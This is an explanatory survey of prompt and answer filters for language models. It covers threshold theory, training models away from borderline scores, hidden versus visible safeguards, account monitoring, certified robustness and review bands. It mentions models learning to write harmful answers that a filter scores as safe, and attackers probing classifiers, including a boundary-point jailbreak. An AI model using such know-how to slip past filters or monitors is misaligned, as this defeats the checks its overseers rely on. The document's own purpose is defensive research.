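A developer can't control how users word their prompts, but can train the model that writes the answers. Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, studied systems in which a filter screens these answers and replaces unsafe ones with a refusal. They wanted the model to avoid answers that score close to the filter's threshold.

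Their case rests on a short theorem. Let t be the score of an answer and τ the threshold. U₀(t) is the average value of showing an answer with that score, and U₁(t) is the average value of blocking it. The theorem has three assumptions:

- Showing an answer never becomes more valuable as its score rises.
- Blocking an answer never becomes less valuable as its score rises.
- The threshold is optimal, which means that U₀(τ) = U₁(τ).

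The system always takes the better action, so its value at each score is the larger of U₀(t) and U₁(t). For any score at or below the threshold,

U₁(t) ≤ U₁(τ) = U₀(τ) ≤ U₀(t)

Showing the answer is therefore the better choice, and it is worth at least as much as it is at the threshold. The reverse argument applies to scores above τ. The system's value is therefore lowest at the threshold and never falls as the score moves away from it in either direction.

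If a wrongful block counts as a loss of 1, a miss counts as a loss of 99, and the scores are calibrated, the best threshold is 0.01. The expected loss is 0 for an answer that scores 0 and 0.99 for one at the threshold, whether the filter shows or blocks it. Above the threshold, the filter blocks the answer, and the expected loss falls to 0.5 at a score of 0.5 and to 0 at a score of 1.

The theorem compares answers from a fixed model. Training changes the model and therefore what the filter's scores mean. If a model learned to write harmful answers that the filter scores as 0.01, those scores would be far from a threshold of 0.5, yet the system would be less safe. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that their method may fail if the filter is confidently wrong about some kinds of harm and the model starts to produce more of those kinds.

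### Rewarding answers that are easy to judge

Ball and Haupt trained their models by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The reward was

reward = usefulness + |t − 0.5|

A separate model rated the usefulness of each answer, and Llama Guard 2 supplied the score t. The second term is largest when t is 0 or 1, so it rewards answers that are clearly safe or clearly unsafe. It rewards clearly unsafe answers because the filter can easily block them.

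The team trained four models on 7,880 prompts: 4,000 jailbreak prompts, 3,000 ordinary ones and 880 harmful questions. Before and after training, they measured how many answers to new prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.9.

| Model | Jailbreak prompts | Harmful questions | Ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5B) | 20% → 3% | 11% → 1% | 1% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 13% → 3% | 13% → 2% | 0% → 0% |
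| Qwen2.5 (14B) | 8% → 0% | 8% → 2% | 0% → 0% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 7% → 3% | 2% → 0% | 1% → 0% |

The training moved scores away from the middle. To test whether the whole system improved, Ball and Haupt had GPT-4.1 rate the results for helpfulness from 1 to 4 and for harmfulness from 0 to 3. A blocked answer counted as harmless and unhelpful. They also trained versions on each half of the reward alone to see what it contributed. Each cell below gives helpfulness, then harmfulness.

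| Model | Before training | Usefulness only | Both terms | Distance from 0.5 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5B) | 2.13, 0.27 | 2.38, 0.15 | 2.26, 0.17 | 1.40, 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 2.72, 0.19 | 2.76, 0.03 | 2.75, 0.04 | 2.75, 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 (14B) | 2.77, 0.14 | 2.79, 0.05 | 2.71, 0.03 | 2.80, 0.05 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 2.63, 0.07 | 2.65, 0.11 | 2.66, 0.04 | 2.67, 0.01 |

When the reward included both the usefulness and distance terms, all four models became less harmful and three became slightly more helpful. Only Gemma clearly benefited from the distance term, since the three Qwen models did about as well or better when the team rewarded usefulness alone. The distance term alone also worked well for the three larger models, but the smallest learned to refuse nearly everything, which is an easy way to earn the reward because a refusal is clearly safe.

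Some of the gains in helpfulness are fragile. When Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the versions trained only on distance, helpfulness fell for every model except the largest, although harmfulness fell for all four. Ball and Haupt trained each version only once, and the answers were at most 96 tokens long. Using a different training algorithm on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen made no significant difference to either rating.

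In one variant, when a prompt seemed unsafe, the team rewarded the model for making its answer as obviously unsafe as possible, expecting the filter to catch it. The filter blocked far more answers, 305 instead of 33 for the largest model, but it still missed some of the more explicit ones. Harmfulness rose for three of the four models, and all four became less helpful.

Ball and Haupt use 0.5 as Llama Guard 2's threshold without showing that it is optimal. If the threshold were 0.01 but distance were still measured from 0.5, an answer scoring 0.01, the worst possible score, would earn 0.49 of the maximum 0.50 for distance. If distance were measured from 0.01 instead, a clearly unsafe answer would earn 0.99 and a clearly safe one only 0.01. The theorem shows that moving away from the threshold helps on each side, but not that equal distances on the two sides are equally good.

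### Does ordinary training cause a pile-up?

Ball and Haupt argue that developers create the problem when they train a model to avoid being filtered, because the model learns to write answers that barely pass. Their experiments don't test this. The first table compares existing models with versions they trained to avoid the middle, and none of these models had been trained to get past Llama Guard 2. Nor had the version rewarded only for usefulness, for which the paper gives no scores.

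The figures for the untrained models aren't evidence of a pile-up at 0.5. The 7–20% of answers to jailbreak prompts that scored between 0.1 and 0.9 could be anywhere in that range, which covers most of the scale. Jailbreak prompts often produce answers that are partly compliant or oddly phrased, and these may simply be harder for the filter to classify.

Whether training makes scores collect just below the threshold probably depends on the reward. If a model loses reward only when the filter blocks its answer, and the threshold is 0.5, a score of 0.49 earns the same reward as 0.01. If the penalty is proportional to the score, lowering the score from 0.49 to 0.01 still increases the reward. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model with each penalty and comparing the scores of their answers. The conference's plain-language summary of *Don't Walk the Line* claims only that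 ordinary training pushes the model to produce "some answers" at the edge.

### What visible verdicts give away

When a filter visibly blocks a prompt, the sender learns which side of the boundary the prompt is on. A published score would also show how far the prompt is from the threshold, and a stated reason would show which policy it seemed to break. This information helps honest users rephrase a question or report a mistake, but it also helps attackers revise their prompts to get past the filter.

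Anthropic faced this choice in June 2026 with its safeguards against using Fable 5 to develop rival language models, which it first hid and then made visible. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the system card's estimate that the hidden version would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. In the visible version, flagged requests would go openly to Opus 4.8. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that software using the model would receive a reason for each refusal.

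Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic explained why it had first hidden the safeguards. The company wrote that "Visible safeguards can be probed", so making them robust takes time. It said it could target hidden safeguards more narrowly and release the model quickly with very few false positives, but it now called this the wrong tradeoff. Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

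This reasoning fits the game described above. If senders can't tell that the filter has caught them, they don't know to reword, and the operator can keep the threshold at 0.5. Once they can tell, the operator has to lower it to 0.3 to stop the same people, which also blocks honest users' prompts that score between 0.3 and 0.5.

The advantage of secrecy may not last, though. Hardt and colleagues warn that information about a classifier can leak and that outsiders can often learn it from the classifier's decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. The secrecy of its scoring formula prompted a campaign to reconstruct the formula from data donated by the public. If a hidden safeguard makes a model's answers worse, users can also notice this by comparing them with other models' answers.

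Ghalme's team also showed that secrecy can make a classifier less accurate. They define the price of opacity as

price of opacity = error when people have to guess the classifier − error when they know it

A small mistake about the threshold can have a large effect, because the people who change their inputs all end up close to it. Suppose the operator sets the threshold at 0.3 and expects senders who start between 0.3 and 0.5 to reword. If they all believe the threshold is 0.32, they will stop just under 0.32 and the filter will block all of them. An error of 0.02 then changes the verdict for everyone who started in a range 0.2 wide.

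Ghalme and colleagues point out that keeping a classifier secret can reduce its errors as well as increase them. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) is similarly cautious about secrecy for classifiers that change over time. When people respond to a weighted average of past versions instead of the current one, the guaranteed maximum number of mistakes can be several times higher.

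These results come from settings like lending, where the institution wants qualified applicants to adapt successfully. They apply less well to a prompt filter, because most honest users never think about the threshold and an attacker's wrong guess benefits the operator. Secrecy may therefore help a filter more than it helps a bank, at least until people work out the rule. But secrecy also makes it hard for anyone outside the company to check a claim that the filter has very few false positives.

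*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (February 2026) reports that an automated attack defeated Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers but triggered many flags in the process. It concludes that operators need to monitor queries in batches as well as one at a time.

### Monitoring the account as well as the prompt

Repeated attempts leave evidence even if the final prompt looks harmless. In the earlier example, the sender needed an average of 76 attempts, so the filter would have flagged about 75 prompts before one got through. A filter that evaluates each prompt separately does not use this information.

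Suppose an operator reviews any account with at least five flags in a day. A user who sends 200 harmless prompts that day, each with a 0.1% chance of a false flag, has about a two in a million chance of reaching five flags. The sender in the example would almost certainly reach five flags long before succeeding.

Specialists are harder to tell apart from attackers. If a filter flags 14% of harmless cybersecurity questions, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did, a security engineer who asks 50 of them has about an 85% chance of getting at least five flags. The operator can also compare the flagged prompts, since an attacker may send dozens of versions of one request while an engineer asks about many different things. This helps only somewhat, because engineers also reword blocked questions.

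This kind of monitoring often happens after the model has answered, so it may come too late to stop an individual dangerous reply. Anthropic lists offline monitoring as an extra layer of protection alongside its classifiers, access controls and the model's safety training.

Monitoring can also let the operator use a less strict threshold. If the risk of losing an account doubles the cost of lowering a prompt's score, from 5 per unit to 10, senders can profitably lower it by at most 0.1. The operator can then stop everyone who starts at 0.5 or above with a threshold of 0.4 instead of 0.3, which lets through honest prompts that score between 0.3 and 0.4. This works only if a banned sender can't easily open another account, so it depends on how carefully the operator checks users' identities.

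## What can be proved about the region around the boundary

A certificate is a proof that no input in a stated region changes a filter's verdict, including inputs that nobody has tried. Red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, covers only the attacks that somebody tried, so even if 10,000 attempts on a filter fail, the next one may still succeed.

A simple formula certifies a linear probe's verdict against any change to its activations smaller than their distance to the boundary. Large neural networks have no such formula. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) noted that exact checks worked only on networks with up to about 100,000 activations, and that stronger attacks had broken many defences that once seemed to work. Their own method does not require analysing the network.

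### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into a new one that decides by vote. It makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the original classifier on all of them and returns the most common verdict. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning verdict, and σ the standard deviation of the noise in each input value. With two classes, no change to the input smaller than

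certified radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result of the vote. With a σ of 0.5, the radius depends on p as follows.

| Probability of the winning verdict (p) | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.16 |
| 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 0.50 | 0 |

The proof looks for the classifier that would make the vote as fragile as possible. Suppose someone moves the input by a distance δ. Of all the classifiers that give the original verdict to a share p of the noisy copies, the worst has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. After the move, the share of copies with the original verdict is

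Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ / σ)

This probability stays above one half as long as δ < σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other classifier with the same p has at least as high a probability, so the guarantee holds however complicated the network is.

Ford's formula for the distance to the nearest mistake is the same as Cohen's, with the error rate μ equal to 1 − p. Ford's formula assumes a flat boundary, while Cohen's does not need that assumption but guarantees only the result of the vote, so the original classifier's output can still change after a tiny edit.

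The guaranteed radius shrinks to zero at the boundary, where the vote is evenly split. No method can avoid this, because an input on the boundary has inputs with the opposite verdict right beside it. A certificate also doesn't show that a verdict is correct, since a filter that allowed every prompt would have a p of 1 and an unlimited radius.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image to compute a lower bound on p, with a 0.1% chance of error. This took 110 seconds per photograph on ImageNet, a large image collection. Fewer copies give weaker guarantees. With 100 copies and a σ of 0.5, a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only 0.75, and a vote of 60 to 40 certifies nothing because the true p could be below 0.5.

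Noise also makes the classifier less accurate. With a σ of 0.25, it got 67% of the photographs right, and 49% were both right and certified to a radius of 0.5. With a σ of 1, it could certify 12% to a radius of 3, but its overall accuracy fell to 44%.

If the vote is too close, the classifier abstains. It abstained on 12% of photographs with 100 copies of each, and on 1% with 10,000. The team warns that an attacker could cause abstentions on purpose. If a prompt filter let prompts through whenever it abstained, attackers could therefore get around the certificate.

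### Smoothing for text

A filter can't add a small number to a word, so researchers use other kinds of noise. *Text-CRS* (2023) adapted smoothing to text classifiers. *CluCERT* (2025) hides some words at random and replaces them with similar ones, while *RS-Del* (2023) deletes parts of the input at random.

Randomly deleting words guarantees a limit on how much a small edit can change the filter's results, because similar prompts often become identical after deletion. Suppose two prompts differ in one word, and the filter checks many copies of each, deleting each word with a probability of 90%. When the differing word is deleted, the same deletions elsewhere leave identical texts, which must get the same verdict. The share of flagged copies can therefore differ by at most 10 percentage points between the two prompts.

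If the filter flags 65% of the copies of one prompt, it must flag at least 55% of the copies of any prompt that differs by one word, so the majority verdict stays the same. By the same argument, a prompt flagged in 99% of copies keeps its verdict after up to six word changes. A prompt flagged in 55% of copies is not guaranteed to keep its verdict after even one change. The drawback is that the filter must judge each prompt from about a tenth of its words.

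*RS-Del* also allows the vote thresholds to be adjusted, which could suit a prompt filter. If the filter blocked a prompt when at least 30% of its copies were flagged as harmful, the guarantee for the prompt flagged in 65% of copies would cover four changes instead of one. Harmless prompts would get weaker guarantees, and the filter would block more of them.

Longer texts stay recognisable after more deletions, so *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) increases the deletion rate with length. Compared with earlier methods, this raised the average certified radius by more than 50% and the median number of texts inside the certified region by up to 30 orders of magnitude. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because allowing even a few more edits greatly increases the number of possible texts. For a text of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, allowing five substitutions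 instead of none increases it by about 33 orders of magnitude.

The team tested the method on reviews, spam and unreliable news, not on safety prompts. They used 1,000 copies of a text for a verdict and 4,000 for a certificate. A filter that handled a million prompts a day this way would have to run a billion times a day for the verdicts alone. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that a certificate usually takes tens to hundreds of thousands of copies, and describes this as impractical for large models.

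Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the number of edits is only a proxy for the difference in meaning. This can make a certificate undesirable for a prompt filter. If the certificate covered one-word changes, the filter would have to give the same verdict on a request to break into a neighbour's car and a request to break into the user's own.

### A certificate made for prompt filters

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) avoids part of this problem by certifying only against added text. Some attacks leave a harmful request intact and add tokens that cause the filter to miss it. The paper's method, erase-and-check, removes tokens from the end of a prompt one at a time, runs the filter on each shortened version and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker has added up to 20 tokens to the end and the method erases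 up to 20, one of the versions must be the original request.

The guarantee therefore covers only harmful prompts that the filter detects when they are unaltered. With Llama 2 as the filter, that was 92% of 520 prompts. With DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained for the task, it was 100% of 120 prompts. The guarantee also doesn't cover attacks that reword the request instead of adding to it.

Every shortened version that erase-and-check examines is another chance for a false positive. For example, "How do I kill a frozen process on my server?" becomes "How do I kill" after enough deletions. Kumar and colleagues reduced this problem by training DistilBERT on shortened harmless prompts. With this classifier, erase-and-check labelled about 98% of harmless prompts correctly, compared with 97% with Llama 2. Those are good results on a small test, but wrongly flagging 2% of ordinary traffic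 would be far too much for many services.

Computation becomes the main obstacle if the extra tokens can be anywhere. A 30-token prompt has about 770,000 versions with up to six tokens erased. With DistilBERT, checking a prompt took 0.32 seconds for up to two scattered tokens and 28 seconds for up to six. Faster variants of the method check only some of the shortened texts, but they have no certificate.

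### Guarantees that depend on the attack

Some other methods take a vote on the protected model's replies instead of using a separate filter. *SmoothLLM* (2023) makes random changes to several copies of a prompt and checks whether the model refuses most of them. Its guarantee assumes that the attack stops working after a certain number of characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces this assumption with a probability that the attack stops working, which researchers have to check for each type of attack.

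Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, first scramble each copy and then repair it, for example by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing. Let α be the chance that the model refuses one altered copy and N the number of copies. The vote will fail with a probability of at most ε if

α ≥ 0.5 + √(ln(1/ε) / (2N))

For a 95% success rate, α has to be at least 0.89 with 10 copies or 0.62 with 100. Voting over many copies can therefore make refusal very reliable even when only a modest majority of the copies are refused. But α depends on the attack, and the formula does not rule out a new attack with an α of 0.3. The guarantee therefore covers the vote for a given α and does not certify a region of prompts.

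Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, claim a certificate for a region. Their method hides a random selection of tokens in each of several copies of the prompt, then takes a vote across the copies. With 70% of the tokens left visible, they report an average certified radius of 14.6 changed tokens. Their proof doesn't support this claim. Let ρ be the chance that a copy hides every changed token. The theorem requires the winning verdict's lead in the vote to exceed 1 − 2ρ, but the proof gives a larger threshold, 2(1 − ρ).

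With 70% of the tokens visible, ρ is 0.3 for a single changed token, so the proof requires a lead of more than 1.4. A unanimous vote gives a lead of only 1, so the method can't certify even one change. Even under the theorem's easier condition, the 100,000 copies the team used could certify at most seven changes. Showing only 10% of the tokens would allow up to six changes under the proof's condition, but the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell to 34% at that setting. The defence may still work well in practice without a proof. In testing, it cut the success rate of one automated attack from 84% to 1.2%.

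### Drawing a box around known harm

In *Beyond Red-Teaming* (May 2026), Kezins, Ekka and colleagues certify only the final layer of a guard model, which turns the model's last activations, x, into the score sigmoid(w·x + b). They collect the activations produced by known harmful texts, draw a box around them and check whether every point in the box scores above the threshold. If so, the final layer will flag any text whose activations fall inside the box.

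The check is quick because each activation contributes separately to the logit. If the box allows activation i to range from lᵢ to uᵢ, the lowest possible logit is

lowest logit = sum of the smaller of wᵢlᵢ and wᵢuᵢ, plus b

The calculation finds the lowest-scoring corner of the box by taking each coordinate's lower limit where its weight is positive and its upper limit where its weight is negative. If this corner scores above the threshold, so does every other point in the box. If not, the corner is a counterexample. The result is exact for the final layer and doesn't require retraining the guard model.

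The team trained three guard models, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, on a public safety dataset. It then studied toxicity with 10,000 harmful exchanges from ToxiGen, each a prompt and a response. It tried a single box around all the exchanges and several smaller boxes around clusters of them. It also tried two thresholds, one from Youden's J and a more cautious one set at the lowest score among 100 known harmful exchanges.

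Every arrangement of boxes contained a counterexample, for all three models and both thresholds. Kezins and colleagues conclude that the classifiers have provable "safety holes" and that good test results can't replace verification.

They also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the harmful activations and calculated the share of each distribution that would score above the threshold, which they call the certified coverage. The table compares it with the share of 100 harmful exchanges that each model caught at the threshold from Youden's J.

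| Guard model | Threshold from Youden's J | Harmful exchanges caught | Coverage | Coverage at the cautious threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 85% | 90% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| BERT | 0.48 | 86% | 55% | 100% |

For Llama, the two thresholds are the same. For BERT, the two coverage figures imply that the fitted distribution's average logit is equivalent to a score of about 0.48 to 0.50, which is almost at the first threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.13 therefore changes coverage substantially.

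Coverage is an estimate that depends on the fitted distribution, so it is not a certificate in the sense that the box test is. It is 31 percentage points lower than the measured detection rate for BERT and 20 points lower for Llama. Either the 100 test exchanges weren't typical or the distributions fit poorly. The team had all 10,000 exchanges and could have counted how many scored above the threshold instead of fitting a distribution.

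### Holes that may match no real prompt

A counterexample in a box may not correspond to any text. Suppose a filter has two activations, with weights of 2 and −1, a constant of 0 and a threshold of 0.5. The activations of every harmful text lie on the line from (1, 0) to (3, 4). Each of them has a logit of 2 and a score of 0.88, so the filter catches them all. But the smallest upright box around the line also contains the point (1, 4), which has a logit of 2 × 1 − 4 = −2 and a score of 0.12, so the box fails the check.

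Kezins and colleagues reduce this problem by rotating each box to line up with the data. In this example, the rotated box shrinks to the line itself and passes the check. But rotation doesn't help with curved clusters. Suppose the harmful texts lie evenly along the curve (x, x²) from x = −1 to x = 1, both weights are 1 and the constant is 0.5. Every text then has a logit of at least 0.25. The box already lines up with the data, yet it contains the empty corner (−1, 0), which has a logit of −0.5.

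Empty corners are a much bigger problem with more activations. With 10,000 harmful texts and 1,000 independent activations of equal spread and weight, the lowest logit of any text would typically be about 4 standard deviations below the average, while the worst corner of the box would be more than 120 below it. A filter could catch all 10,000 texts by a wide margin and still fail the check.

The boxes in the study also matched harmful content poorly. The team built each box from 9,900 of the harmful exchanges and tested it on others. The box for Llama contained only 23% of the other harmful exchanges, so even if it had passed the check, the result would not have covered the remaining 77%. The box for GPT-2 contained 83% of them, but also between 44% and 65% of the harmless ones, depending on how the paper calculates precision. Even a perfect filter would fail the check on that box, because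 it would give those harmless exchanges low scores.

The team's strongest reply is that some real harmful exchanges scored very low. The lowest score was 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, all below both thresholds. These exchanges were among the 10,000 that the single boxes enclosed, so those boxes were certain to fail. The classifiers therefore miss some texts labelled harmful, but the team found these misses through ordinary testing, by running the classifiers on known examples.

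Such misses were also to be expected, since even the cautious threshold, set from 100 known exchanges, should miss roughly 100 in 10,000 new ones from the same source. Some of the misses are debatable. In one of the paper's examples, the user lists sexist remarks and the model replies with an irrelevant comment about news articles, so the right label depends on whether the filter should judge the prompt or the response.

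Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that they can't turn a counterexample back into text. A counterexample is harmless if no text can produce activations like it, but failing to find such a text doesn't prove that none exists. Someone would have to red-team the filter by searching for prompts whose activations come close to the counterexample, and the box test could suggest where to look.

### A stability bound that failed

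Another attempt to prove that a filter's boundary is stable ended in a correction. *HoloAegis* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that turns a prompt into a list of numbers and compares it with nearby reference points for harmful and harmless text. Each reference point is the centre of a cluster of training examples. The first version of the paper, from August 2026, included a bound on how far the boundary could move if the filter used all the training examples instead of the centres.

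In September the team withdrew the bound because the proof averaged the noise over all the examples, while the filter uses only the nearest few. The team now conjectures that a small change to the numbers that represent a prompt should move the score less if the filter uses cluster centres than if it uses every example. In its measurements, the score moved 0.44 to 0.66 times as much with centres as with every example.

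The formula that Li and colleagues fitted to these measurements has a problem of its own. With k for the number of nearest centres the filter uses and K for the total number, it is

ratio = 0.44 + 0.23 × √(k / K)

The ratio given by the formula rises as the filter uses a larger share of the centres, but the measured ratio falls. For 10 centres out of 300, the formula gives 0.48 and the measured ratio was 0.60. For 100 out of 300, the formula gives 0.57 and the measured ratio was 0.48.

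The centres also gave no advantage when the team disguised the prompts by replacing letters with similar-looking characters. The AUC fell from 95.8% to 88.1% with the centres and from 95.5% to 88.4% with all the examples.

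## How uncertain prompts can get a second look

A filter that can only block or allow will get many of the prompts near its boundary wrong, and no certificate covers a prompt on the boundary. The operator can also let the filter hold uncertain prompts until a better judge has reviewed them. Each review takes time or money, so the operator needs a rule for choosing which prompts to review.

### Chow's rule

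*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the third option to work by Chow in 1970, which weighed the loss from a wrong answer against the loss from declining to answer. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the general rule that a classifier should decline whenever the expected loss from its verdict is at least as large as the loss from declining.

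Suppose blocking a harmless prompt carries a loss of 1, passing a harmful one a loss of 20, and a review a loss of 0.3, and the reviewer is always right. If a prompt has a probability p of being harmful, the expected loss is 20p for passing it and 1 − p for blocking it. Passing has a lower expected loss than review if p is below 0.015, and blocking does if p is above 0.7. The filter should send prompts between these two thresholds for review.

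| Probability of harm | Cost of passing | Cost of blocking | Cost of a review | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.995 | 0.30 | Pass |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.30 | Review |
| 0.50 | 10.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Review |
| 0.90 | 18.00 | 0.10 | 0.30 | Block |

Without reviews, the threshold would be 1/21, or about 0.048, where passing and blocking a prompt each have an expected loss of 0.95. Reviews are therefore worthwhile for some prompts as long as each review adds a loss of less than 0.95. The review band extends much further above 0.048 than below it, because the expected loss from passing a prompt rises 20 times as fast with p as the expected loss from blocking it falls.

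If both kinds of mistake carry a penalty of 1, the band of probabilities sent for review is symmetric around 0.5. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a review penalty of 0.2, for which the band runs from 0.2 to 0.8. The filter doesn't need exact probabilities outside the band, because a prompt gets the same verdict at 0.88 as at 0.96.

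Reviewers make mistakes, and this narrows the band of prompts worth reviewing. Suppose the reviewer misses 5% of harmful prompts and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones. The expected loss from a review is then 0.32 + 0.98p. The band's lower limit rises only from 0.015 to 0.017, but its upper limit falls from 0.70 to 0.34. Because the reviewer sometimes lets harmful prompts through, the filter should block prompts that are probably harmful instead of sending them for review.

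### Sending the wrong prompts to review

Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and co-authors, who showed that the rule does badly when the estimates are far off and proposed a separate limit for each class instead.

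Suppose a filter's logits are all three times as large as they should be. With limits of 0.015 and 0.7, it would review only prompts whose true probability of harm is between 20% and 57%. A prompt with a 15% chance of being harmful would get a score of about 0.005 and pass without review. The expected cost of passing it is 3, ten times the cost of reviewing it.

Dividing the logits by three would repair that filter, but it wouldn't help with prompts that a filter misclassifies with high confidence. Lek and colleagues measured how often guard models were wrong with a confidence above 90%. Qwen3Guard was among the best at ranking harmful texts above harmless ones, yet it made such errors considerably more often than the team's own LLaDA-Guard. In the example, a harmless prompt that scores above 0.9 never reaches the reviewer, so the user gets a refusal.

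Even an accurate measure of uncertainty can pick the wrong cases for a second look, because handing a text to a larger model is useful only if the small model is wrong and the large one is right. In *SafeRoute*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) paired the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 with the 8-billion-parameter version and tested the pair on three sets of prompts and three sets of prompts with responses. One text that met this condition was a question about hiding a body in the video game *Hitman*, along with its answer. The small model labeled it harmful, and the large one correctly labeled it safe.

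On one test set, the small model was wrong and the large one right for only 5.09% of the texts. The small model had an F1 of 67.0% and the large one 70.5%. A hypothetical router that sent exactly those texts to the large model would reach 81.0%. It would beat the large model alone because the small one is sometimes right when the large one is wrong.

Lee's team first tried the obvious method of handing over every text that the small model scored between about 0.11 and 0.89. This had an average F1 of only 0.35 at finding the useful handovers, and temperature scaling reduced it to 0.17. Scaling doesn't change which texts the model is least sure about, so the drop must come from keeping the same limits. Presumably the scores moved towards 0.5 and many more texts fell within the limits, most of which the small model had judged correctly.

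The team then trained a small network to predict useful handovers from the small guard's activations, which raised the F1 to 0.50. On OpenAI's moderation prompts, though, uncertainty alone did better, with 0.42 against 0.35. A filter score of 0.5 means that the filter is uncertain, but a larger model may be just as uncertain about a prompt on which careful people disagree.

### Review bands with guarantees

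Conformal prediction sets limits on a filter's errors without trusting its probabilities. It needs only a sample of prompts that people have confirmed as harmless. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which applies the method to phishing messages, gives the formula for a new text's p-value:

p-value = (1 + number of harmless examples that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

Here n is the size of the sample. If an operator has 999 harmless prompts and four of them score at least as high as a new one, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. This means that a harmless prompt would rarely score so high, not that the new prompt has a 0.5% chance of being harmless.

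An operator could block prompts with a p-value of 0.001 or less and review the rest up to 0.05. On average, the filter would then block at most 0.1% of harmless prompts, and block or review at most 5%. These limits hold even if the scores are badly calibrated, as long as future harmless prompts come from the same source as the sample. The method doesn't limit how many harmful prompts get through, and as *ConformalGuard* acknowledges, it doesn't improve how the filter ranks prompts.

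To limit how many harmful prompts a filter misses, an operator needs to test it on a sample of them. If a filter with a fixed threshold catches all 59 prompts in a sample, the operator can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of harmful prompts from the same source, though attackers may use prompts from other sources.

Medical researchers have used a related method to sort patients into high-risk, low-risk and uncertain groups. According to *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), the method guarantees how often the high-risk and low-risk labels are right. To get the same guarantee, a filter would need a sample with the same share of harmful prompts as real traffic, which is hard to collect when only one prompt in 10,000 is harmful.

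Some guards have no score to set a threshold on, because an ordinary language model writes the verdict. For these, *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) generates different versions of the guard's instructions and tests them on held-out data, so that the chosen version meets an error limit with high probability. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), which studies language models that grade other models' answers, shows that a guarantee can also cover a second look. Sending uncertain cases to another evaluation method settled more of them than abstaining did, and the share of accepted verdicts that were wrong stayed within the target.

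Tests of abstention on guard models are less encouraging. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) trained separate models to predict whether a guard's verdict was right. They used 13 datasets, ranging from plain harmful requests to instructions hidden in documents, and always tested these predictors on a dataset left out of their training. The three guards (Granite Guardian, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard) were right 58–69% of the time on average. To reduce the error rate among accepted verdicts to 15%, the best predictors had to set aside 48–62.5% of all verdicts.

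These datasets are much harder than ordinary traffic, so a real service would need fewer reviews. But on unfamiliar material, a guard also makes mistakes outside a narrow band around the threshold, so an operator who reviews only that band would miss some of them.

Faulkner's team also showed GPT-5.4 ten examples and then had it classify each verdict as right or wrong. Reversing every verdict it classified as wrong would raise accuracy from 58% to 84% for Granite Guardian and by 11 to 14 points for the other two guards. GPT-5.4 is far more capable than any of the guards, so it might achieve much of this gain by judging the texts directly, without their verdicts.

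### Constitutional Classifiers++

The best-documented second look in a commercial system is a two-stage exchange filter that Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026. A linear probe on the protected model's activations screens every exchange. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 also examines the exchange.

The probe produces a logit at every token, so a single odd token could cause a false alarm. To prevent this, the team averaged the logits over the last 16 tokens during training. If 15 tokens have a logit of −2 and one has a logit of 8, the average is −1.4 and the exchange looks harmless. Sixteen tokens in a row with a logit of 1 would look harmful. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens worked less well. In use, the system keeps a running average that favours recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

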